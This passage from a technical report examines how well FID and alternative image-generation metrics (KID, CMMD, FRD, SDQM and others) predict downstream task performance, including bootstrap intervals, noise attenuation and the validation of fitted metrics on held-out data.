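The formula assumes that the scores are normally distributed, which they may not be. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, recommend the bootstrap instead, which imitates repeating the study by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the existing data. They compared three versions, which resampled the summarisation systems, the documents, or both.

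To find out which version worked best, they split the systems and documents into halves, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. Over 1,000 splits of each of three datasets, the intervals contained that correlation 58% to 70% of the time when only documents were redrawn, and 82% to 98% of the time when both systems and documents were redrawn.

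The same choice arises with generators. A bootstrap that redraws only test images describes the uncertainty for these particular generators, while most readers want to know about generators that the study didn't include. A suitable procedure is:

1. Draw generators at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original study. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each generator drawn, redraw its training runs in the same way.
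3. Redraw the test images, using the same selection for every generator, and average each generator's performance on them over its runs.
4. Recalculate the agreement between FID and performance, ignoring pairs that consist of a generator and its own copy.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

With seven generators, each draw contains only four or five different ones on average, so the interval will be rough. No resampling method can add variety that was missing from the original selection. Even in summarisation, where Deutsch and colleagues had 16 systems and 100 documents in one dataset, the interval for tau between human ratings and the widely used metric ROUGE-2 ran from −0.09 to 0.84. At −0.09 the metric gets more than half of the pairs wrong, and at 0.84 it gets fewer than a tenth wrong.

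One metric can be reliably better than another even when their wide intervals overlap, because both score the same generators against the same reference and so share much of their error. Deutsch and colleagues test the difference by putting both metrics on the same scale, randomly swapping their scores, and counting how often the swapped scores produce a gap in agreement as large as the real one. To compare FID with KID, a researcher could randomly swap the two scores for each generator.

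### Checkpoints are not independent observations

All these calculations assume that the generators are independent observations, but checkpoints from one training run are not independent. If FID and accuracy both improve steadily during a run, ten checkpoints will give a tau of 1.0 and a p-value below one in a million, even if they improve for unrelated reasons.

The retinal study reports a p-value below 0.01 for the StyleGAN3 reversal, but the calculation counts ten checkpoints of one model as ten separate generators. The reversal occurred in that run and might not occur in another.

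The remedy is to resample whole training runs in the bootstrap, keeping each run's checkpoints together, but this requires many runs. The retinal study's 24 candidates came from three models, which can form only ten different bootstrap samples, far too few for a meaningful interval. Training the same generator with several seeds and calculating tau separately for each run would be more informative than saving more checkpoints.

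### How noise in the reference weakens a correlation

The downstream task is the reference, but one training run measures a generator's usefulness imprecisely. Random error in either measure pulls the correlation towards zero on average. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of FID × reliability of task performance)

Reliability is the share of the variance between generators that reflects real differences, or true variance divided by true variance plus error variance.

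Suppose the true correlation between FID and accuracy is −0.8 and FID has a reliability of 0.95. Suppose also that true accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across generators, and that accuracy varies between seeds with the same standard deviation. With one run per generator, the reliability of accuracy is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, and the expected correlation is −0.8 × √(0.95 × 0.5), or about −0.55. Averaging five runs per generator divides the error variance by five, which raises the reliability to 0.83 and strengthens the expected correlation to about −0.71.

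| Runs per generator | Reliability of accuracy | Expected correlation with FID | Pairs a perfect metric would appear to order correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.55 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.64 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.83 | −0.71 | 87% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | −0.78 | 100% |

The last column, which assumes normal distributions, shows that with one run per generator, even a metric that ranked the generators perfectly by true accuracy would appear to get a quarter of the pairs wrong. Its tau would average 0.5, just short of significance with ten generators. A study should therefore report this ceiling next to FID's result, as *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* recommends for text metrics.

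That paper also points out that a biased metric with little random error can be more accurate than an unbiased but noisy reference. In its translation data, the metric BERTScore predicted which of two systems was better about as accurately as 600 human judgements per system did. The same is true in the invented example, where FID's correlation with a generator's true accuracy is 0.78 in absolute value and a single training run's is 0.71. FID is therefore a better way to choose among these generators than training one classifier on each. With two runs per generator, training classifiers becomes the better method.

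Noise mattered much less for the translation metrics. WMT had collected over 1,300 human judgements per system, and noise in those judgements accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of BERTScore's 10.2% error rate. Most of the rest was bias. Noise could matter more in a test of FID that uses only one or two runs per generator.

If more generators are available, testing them is a better use of training runs than repeating runs on the same ones. With 35 training runs, a researcher could test seven generators five times each or 35 generators once each. In the example, the first plan gives an expected correlation of −0.71, which is short of the magnitude of about 0.75 required for significance with seven generators. The second gives a weaker expected correlation of −0.55, but the threshold with 35 generators is only 0.33. Some repeats are still necessary to measure the noise.

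### When correcting for noise misleads

To estimate the true correlation, the researcher first estimates the reliability, then divides the observed correlation by the square root in the formula. With k runs per generator, let V be the variance of the generators' average performances and W the average variance between runs of the same generator. The reliability of the averages is then 1 − (W/k)/V. In the example with five runs, V is about 0.30 and W is 0.25, so the reliability is about 0.83.

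The formula is for linear correlation, so it doesn't apply exactly to Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho. It also assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to the true values, and that errors in FID are unrelated to errors in accuracy. The last assumption fails if a researcher uses the same small sample of generated images to calculate FID and train the classifier. An unlucky sample then makes both results worse, which can strengthen the observed correlation, and the correction exaggerates it further. Drawing separate samples for FID and training avoids this.

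Retraining the generator can cause the same problem, since a bad seed may worsen both its FID and its images' value for training. The resulting difference is real for someone choosing between two finished networks, but for someone choosing between two types of generator it is partly luck, and that part counts as error.

Varying the seed doesn't reveal every kind of error. If the test set contains few images of a certain kind, every run will undervalue generators that are good at producing it, but reliability will look high because the runs agree with one another. FID's sample-size bias is hidden in the same way. The correction removes only the effect of random error, so these biases remain.

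With few generators, the corrected correlation can fall outside the possible range of −1 to 1. If the observed correlation were −0.75 with one run per generator, the correction would give −1.09. The correction also multiplies the uncertainty by the same factor as the correlation, so it can't make an inconclusive study conclusive. Researchers should report the uncorrected correlation first, then the corrected one with its interval and the reliabilities used to compute it.

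### Giving less weight to near-ties

Counting pairs correctly or incorrectly ordered makes no allowance for pairs that the reference can't separate. Thompson and colleagues propose soft pairwise accuracy, which WMT adopted in 2024 and IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* also uses. For two systems i and j, let hᵢⱼ be the p-value for i being better than j according to human ratings, and mᵢⱼ the p-value according to the metric. A value near 0 means confidence that i is better, near 1 that j is, and 0.5 that they are tied. The measure averages the following credit over all pairs:

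credit = 1 − |hᵢⱼ − mᵢⱼ|

If the human ratings give 0.4 and the metric gives 0.6, they rank the two systems differently, but both with low confidence. Ordinary pairwise accuracy gives no credit, while the soft version gives 0.8. If the ratings show a tie and the metric gives 0 or 1, the metric scores 0.5 either way.

The change made comparisons between metrics more precise. On six datasets from 2022 and 2023, soft pairwise accuracy yielded 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics than ordinary pairwise accuracy. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the soft version separated the metrics into 20 groups instead of 10, although the scores hardly changed.

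Soft pairwise accuracy has to be adapted before it can be applied to FID. Thompson and colleagues calculate p-values by swapping two systems' scores on individual sentences. FID has no score for an individual image, so a researcher would have to swap images between two generated sets and recompute FID each time. The p-values for the downstream task would have to reflect differences between seeds as well as between test images. With 50,000 images, the p-values for FID will indicate near-certainty about even tiny differences, and soft pairwise accuracy will penalise FID whenever two generators tie on the downstream task.

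### Other lessons from language metrics

A difference in a metric can be statistically reliable and still too small to matter. Lavie and colleagues found that a gap of 0.87 BLEU points had an 80% chance of being statistically significant, but the gap had to reach 3.0 points for an 80% chance that people's ratings would support it. The advice to treat FID gaps below about 2% as inconclusive addresses only statistical reliability, because it is based on variation in FID itself. Finding how large an FID gap must be for an 80% chance that task results would support it would require FID and task results for many pairs of generators, and the answer might differ from one task to another.

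A metric becomes less trustworthy when developers optimise for it. When Lavie and colleagues kept only translation systems that were unlikely to have been tuned on automatic metrics, the agreement between the metric COMET-22 and human ratings rose from 0.709 to 0.770. Agreement for BLEU, a less likely target for tuning, barely changed. Some image generators now train to minimise FID directly, so a test of FID should report agreement with and without those generators.

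WMT also includes deliberately limited metrics to detect tests that are too easy. One of them uses only the original text, not the translation, so it shouldn't be able to identify the better system. Its soft pairwise accuracy was 0.509, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. If it had scored well, something other than translation quality would have been affecting the results. A test of FID can use the guidance value or the number of training steps in the same way, since guidance alone beat FID in the detection experiment with 18 generated sets.

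## What to use when FID fails the test

If FID ranks generators badly for some task, the most reliable replacement is performance on the task itself. Measuring it takes the most time per candidate, but often less than people expect. When Nam and colleagues timed it for object detection on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip, training their detector took an average of 1.3 hours per set of generated images, or about 26 hours for 20 sets. The metric they designed to replace this training took 12.7 minutes per set, or 4.2 hours in all. For a choice made once, avoiding a proxy is worth an extra day on one chip. A faster test makes more sense with hundreds of candidates or several runs of each.

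### Shortening the task

A researcher can shorten the task by using a smaller model, fewer images or fewer passes through the data, but any of these can change which generator scores best. If a generator can produce only 2,000 distinct pictures, about 12% of the images in a training set of 500 would be repeats, compared with about 98% in a set of 100,000. The repetition would hardly affect the generator's score on the short test, but would lower it severely on the full one. Stopping training early can also change the ranking, because it may favour generators that make simple, typical pictures, which a model learns from quickly.

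The short version therefore needs its own check. The researcher picks perhaps eight candidates of different kinds and quality, runs both versions on them, and compares the rankings. It also helps to record how much full-length performance the researcher would lose by choosing the short version's winner. If the two versions agree, the researcher can screen every candidate with the short one, then use the full one to choose among the best few.

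The check reduces the time saved. At 1.3 hours per full run, quarter-length runs on 20 candidates take 6.5 hours, full runs on eight for the check take about 10, and full runs on the best five take up to 6.5. The total is about 23 hours, compared with 26 for full runs on all 20, so the saving is hardly worth the trouble. With 200 candidates, the total would be about 82 hours instead of 260.

Simionescu and Costa's GUIDE protocol shortens the task further. For images, it uses ExtraTrees, an ensemble of decision trees that trains much faster than a large neural network. GUIDE calculates utility by dividing the gain from adding generated images by the gain from adding the same number of new real ones. If F1 is 0.70 with the original real images, 0.74 with more real ones and 0.72 with generated ones, the generated images have a utility of 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.5. If the extra real images raise F1 by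 0.001 or less, GUIDE gives no utility value, because the task has too little room for improvement to measure one.

In a controlled experiment, Simionescu and Costa replaced a growing share of the generated samples with copies of the training data. As the share grew, the samples mixed more closely with the real ones, but the gain from adding them declined. A measure of resemblance would have favoured the copies, while the low-compute task test did not. A user would still have to check whether decision trees rank image generators in the same order as a large network, as with any other shortened version of the test.

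### Changing the distance

Replacing FID's formula costs almost nothing, since the features are already there. KID averages its kernel, k, over pairs of images to get the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are real images, y and y′ are generated ones, and E means the average over all such pairs. If the two distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. The calculation doesn't use a covariance table, and the usual estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples is correct at any sample size. This helps explain why KID did better than FID with a few hundred images in Nam and colleagues' experiment, though a single estimate can still be noisy.

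The choice of kernel determines which differences the distance can detect. KID normally uses a cubic polynomial kernel. With one feature, the kernel is (xy + 1)³, and the distance depends only on the averages of x, x² and x³. CLIP-MMD (CMMD) uses CLIP features and a Gaussian kernel, which responds to any difference between two distributions.

Suppose the real feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the generated feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two have the same mean and variance, so the Fréchet distance is zero. The average of x³ is also zero for both, so KID's cubic kernel gives zero too. A Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives about 0.04. So although KID fixes FID's sample-size bias, it can still miss the empty space between two clusters.

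### Changing the features

The other part of FID that can be replaced is Inception-v3, the feature extractor. CLIP's features tend to reflect what people mention in captions, while DINOv2 learns its features without captions or labels. Changing the extractor changes which differences between images count as large, but there is no general reason to expect those differences to be the ones that matter for a given task.

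Stein and colleagues found that DINOv2 features agreed much better with human judgement. Results for downstream tasks are less encouraging. On retinal images, Wu and colleagues found that new features hardly changed the rankings, and in detection, Marian and colleagues found no metric that worked on all their datasets. The table shows results from a more direct comparison by Nam and colleagues, given as Spearman's rho with detector performance (1 is perfect agreement) on COCO and on VisDrone, a collection of photographs taken from drones.

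| Metric | COCO | VisDrone |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| KID | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Fréchet distance, CLIP features | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 features | 0.67 | 0.88 |

CLIP features were better than Inception's on one dataset and worse on the other. Switching from Inception to DINOv2 because it matches human judgement would have given worse results on COCO.

The extractor should also be independent of the generator. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tests a sampling method on several generators, including SeFi-Image, which produces images in a space built on DINOv2 features. The method had the best DINOv2 distance in all nine comparisons and the best CMMD in eight. The exception was on SeFi-Image, for which the paper describes CMMD as the more independent measure.

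A feature extractor trained on images from the same field may help. *Assessment of Conditional Diffusion Model for Synthetic Histopathology Image Generation* (2026) trained networks on generated tissue images to outline cell nuclei. It concludes that pathology-specific versions of FID and the Inception Score may track the networks' performance more closely than the standard metrics do.

### Separating fidelity from coverage

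Precision and recall separately measure two faults that FID combines: unrealistic images and images that are too much alike. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn around a real image in feature space, where each sphere's radius is the distance to that image's k-th nearest real neighbour. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated images. An outlying generated image can inflate recall because its sphere is very large. Coverage avoids this problem by using the spheres around the real images and measuring the share that contain at least one generated image.

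*M3-Score* (2026), a metric for radiology images, adds memorisation as a third separate score, which would help in the cases where a low FID came from near-copies.

Separate scores help show what is wrong with a generator, but they don't always settle which generator to pick. If one has better fidelity and another has better coverage, how much weight each score should get depends on the task and on whether the generated images will replace real ones or be added to them. One way to set the weights is to learn them from task results.

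### SDQM, a metric for object detection

The Synthetic Dataset Quality Metric (SDQM) of Zenith and colleagues does this for detection. Its ingredients include:

- versions of precision and recall;
- how easily a neural network can tell real images from synthetic ones;
- how well the brightness, the number and classes of objects, and the sizes and positions of their boxes match;
- V-information, which measures how much a detector learns from the synthetic images that helps it on real ones.

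A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, combines these into a predicted detection score.

Zenith and colleagues built and tested SDQM on three pairs of real and simulated image collections: aircraft seen from above, industrial metal objects, and vehicles seen from above. The simulated images came from 3D graphics software, so the results don't show how SDQM would rank GANs or diffusion models. They used a search algorithm to pick hundreds of subsets with different precision, recall and novelty. They then trained a small detector, YOLO11n, on each subset for ten passes and tested it on real images.

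SDQM's correlation with detector performance was 0.87 (0.68 by rank), but the test data were not independent in the way a new user would need. Zenith and colleagues shuffled the pooled results before splitting them into fitting and test sets, so every collection could appear in both. They had also used the metal objects to choose the feature extractor. The table comparing SDQM with older metrics leaves out FID, so it doesn't show how much better SDQM is than FID.

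The result is even less surprising given how V-information is computed. Zenith and colleagues train YOLO11n on the synthetic images for ten passes, with most of the network frozen, and test it on real ones. The reference is also YOLO11n after ten passes, so the ingredient that correlated best with the reference was a reduced version of the reference itself. This is a sensible way to build a predictor, but it leaves open whether SDQM can predict the performance of a fully trained detector or one of another design.

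It also affects the claimed time saving. SDQM took 6 minutes 21 seconds on one dataset, compared with over 11 hours for 500 passes of training. At that rate, a ten-pass training run, the kind whose results SDQM learned to predict, would take about 13 minutes.

### The Fréchet Radiomic Distance

In *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024; journal version January 2026) adapted FID to medical scans without fitting anything to task results. FRD keeps the Fréchet distance but replaces Inception's features with 464 radiomic ones, which are fixed formulas that radiology researchers use to describe brightness and texture. One feature might measure how often two neighbouring pixels have similar grey levels. The software computes the features on the scan and on filtered copies that isolate fine or coarse detail, then rescales each feature by its spread in the reference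 images. The final score is the logarithm of the distance.

In their main test, Konz and colleagues used six models that translate one kind of scan into another, such as a spine MRI into a CT scan, and four datasets covering the breast, brain, spine and abdomen. They correlated each metric with performance on segmentation, detection and classification. A lower distance should go with better performance, so a perfect metric would have a correlation of −1.

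| Metric | Average correlation, all tasks | Segmentation, without the abdomen |
|---|---|---|
| FRD | −0.43 | −0.58 |
| Fréchet distance, RadImageNet features | −0.36 | −0.70 |
| FID | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| KID | −0.17 | −0.42 |
| CMMD | −0.08 | −0.08 |

FRD did best overall, but RadImageNet features did better on segmentation when the abdominal dataset was left out. In Woodland and colleagues' study, the same features ranked generators erratically compared with specialists' judgement, so a feature extractor can do poorly against one reference and well against another.

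On the spine scans, FID, KID and CMMD all ranked MUNIT first, although its scans led to the worst bone segmentation (a Dice score of 0.101). FRD correctly ranked CUT first, with a Dice score of 0.277, but it ranked GcGAN second, even though GcGAN was second worst on the task at 0.126.

FRD has no fitted weights, so the task results test it more fairly than they test SDQM. The test is not fully independent, though, because Konz and colleagues compared several designs, including a kernel distance, before choosing this one. Each correlation also uses only six models, so a single correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be significant.

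A bigger gap is that the task models learned from real scans and were only tested on the translated ones. Like the test on Deo and colleagues' damaged brain scans, this one can't detect missing variety. FRD may well predict how useful scans are as training data, but this experiment doesn't test that.

FRD's clearest advantage over FID is with small sets of images. It stayed stable with as few as ten images, whereas FID drifted as the number fell. Konz and colleagues attribute FRD's stability to the fact that a few features dominate its distance, which leaves less to estimate.

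### Testing a fitted metric on unseen data

Once a metric has been fitted to a task's results, those results can no longer serve as an independent check on it. Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility*. Their metric, SADGE, combines how similar real and synthetic images look with how many points a matching program can pair up between them. They fitted its three weights to 21 datasets from seven benchmark families, and its correlation with task performance on those same datasets was 0.83.

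They then fitted the weights to some datasets and tested them on the rest. When they fitted to three datasets, the typical correlation was 1.00 on those three and 0.61 on the others. With ten, it was 0.76 on the others. When they held out whole families, the median correlation rose from 0.53 when fitting to two families to 0.84 when fitting to five, but 19% of all such splits gave a negative correlation. A user with a new kind of data can't know in advance whether theirs is one of those cases. Bartkowiak and colleagues also point out that these tests refitted only the weights and scaling, not the choice of the two ingredients.

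Choosing the best of many metrics is also a kind of fitting, even if none of them has weights. Nam and colleagues' metric, Conditional-Composition Domain Match (CCDM), groups images by the number and size of their objects. It measures a distance within each group, then adds a penalty if the groups have different shares in the real and generated sets. CCDM can use any distance, and they tried 16 distances with two ways of grouping. The winner on each dataset beat FID easily. The table also shows how each winner did on the other dataset.

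| Metric | COCO | VisDrone |
|---|---|---|
| CCDM version that won on COCO | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| CCDM version that won on VisDrone | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| FID | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The metric that did best on each dataset did worse than FID on the other. When this report compared the metrics by the worse of their two correlations, plain FID beat all 47 other FID versions and distances in the published table.

A fair test holds out everything a future user might change, so it needs datasets from outside the collections used for fitting, other kinds of generators, and a task model with a different design. The metric's designers must settle on the features, distance and weights before anyone looks at the held-out results. If the metric then fails and they revise it, they need another unseen dataset.

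A metric can also lose its independence later, when developers start training generators to improve the score. *AdvFD* (2026) describes a learned noise pattern that lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 while visibly damaging the images. Such training doesn't always do harm, and segmentation improved when *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) trained generators of CT and MRI scans to reduce a Fréchet distance. The segmentation result is the evidence of improvement there, since the training was bound to lower the distance.

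### Where FID is still useful

FID has worked best for comparing versions of a single model with everything else held fixed. Nam and colleagues' high correlations for FID came mostly from versions of one generator that followed the same object layouts. Konz and colleagues compared an early StyleGAN2 checkpoint with a later one that had processed ten times as many training images. FID ranked the later checkpoint higher on all four types of scan, while CMMD ranked the two incorrectly on breast MRI. This comparison was easy because the early images were visibly worse, but often someone only needs to catch a failed training run.

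The layouts matter because FID responds weakly to the mix of objects. In another test, Nam and colleagues found that FID ranked a set of aerial video frames dominated by one class, scene or object size above balanced sets from a different source, apparently because it came from the same footage as the reference. They assumed the balanced sets would be more useful and didn't train detectors to confirm it, but a detector trained on only one kind of scene is unlikely to do well on others.

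FID can fail even when the procedure is fixed. In the retinal study, the StyleGAN3 checkpoints all came from one model, and FID ranked them almost backwards. Training the task model on images from four or five widely spaced checkpoints is a worthwhile check before relying on FID for a long series of experiments. If task performance improves as FID falls, FID can guide routine choices, provided it is computed with the same real images, sample size and software each time. The check has to be repeated when the dataset, the task or the way the images are used in training changes.
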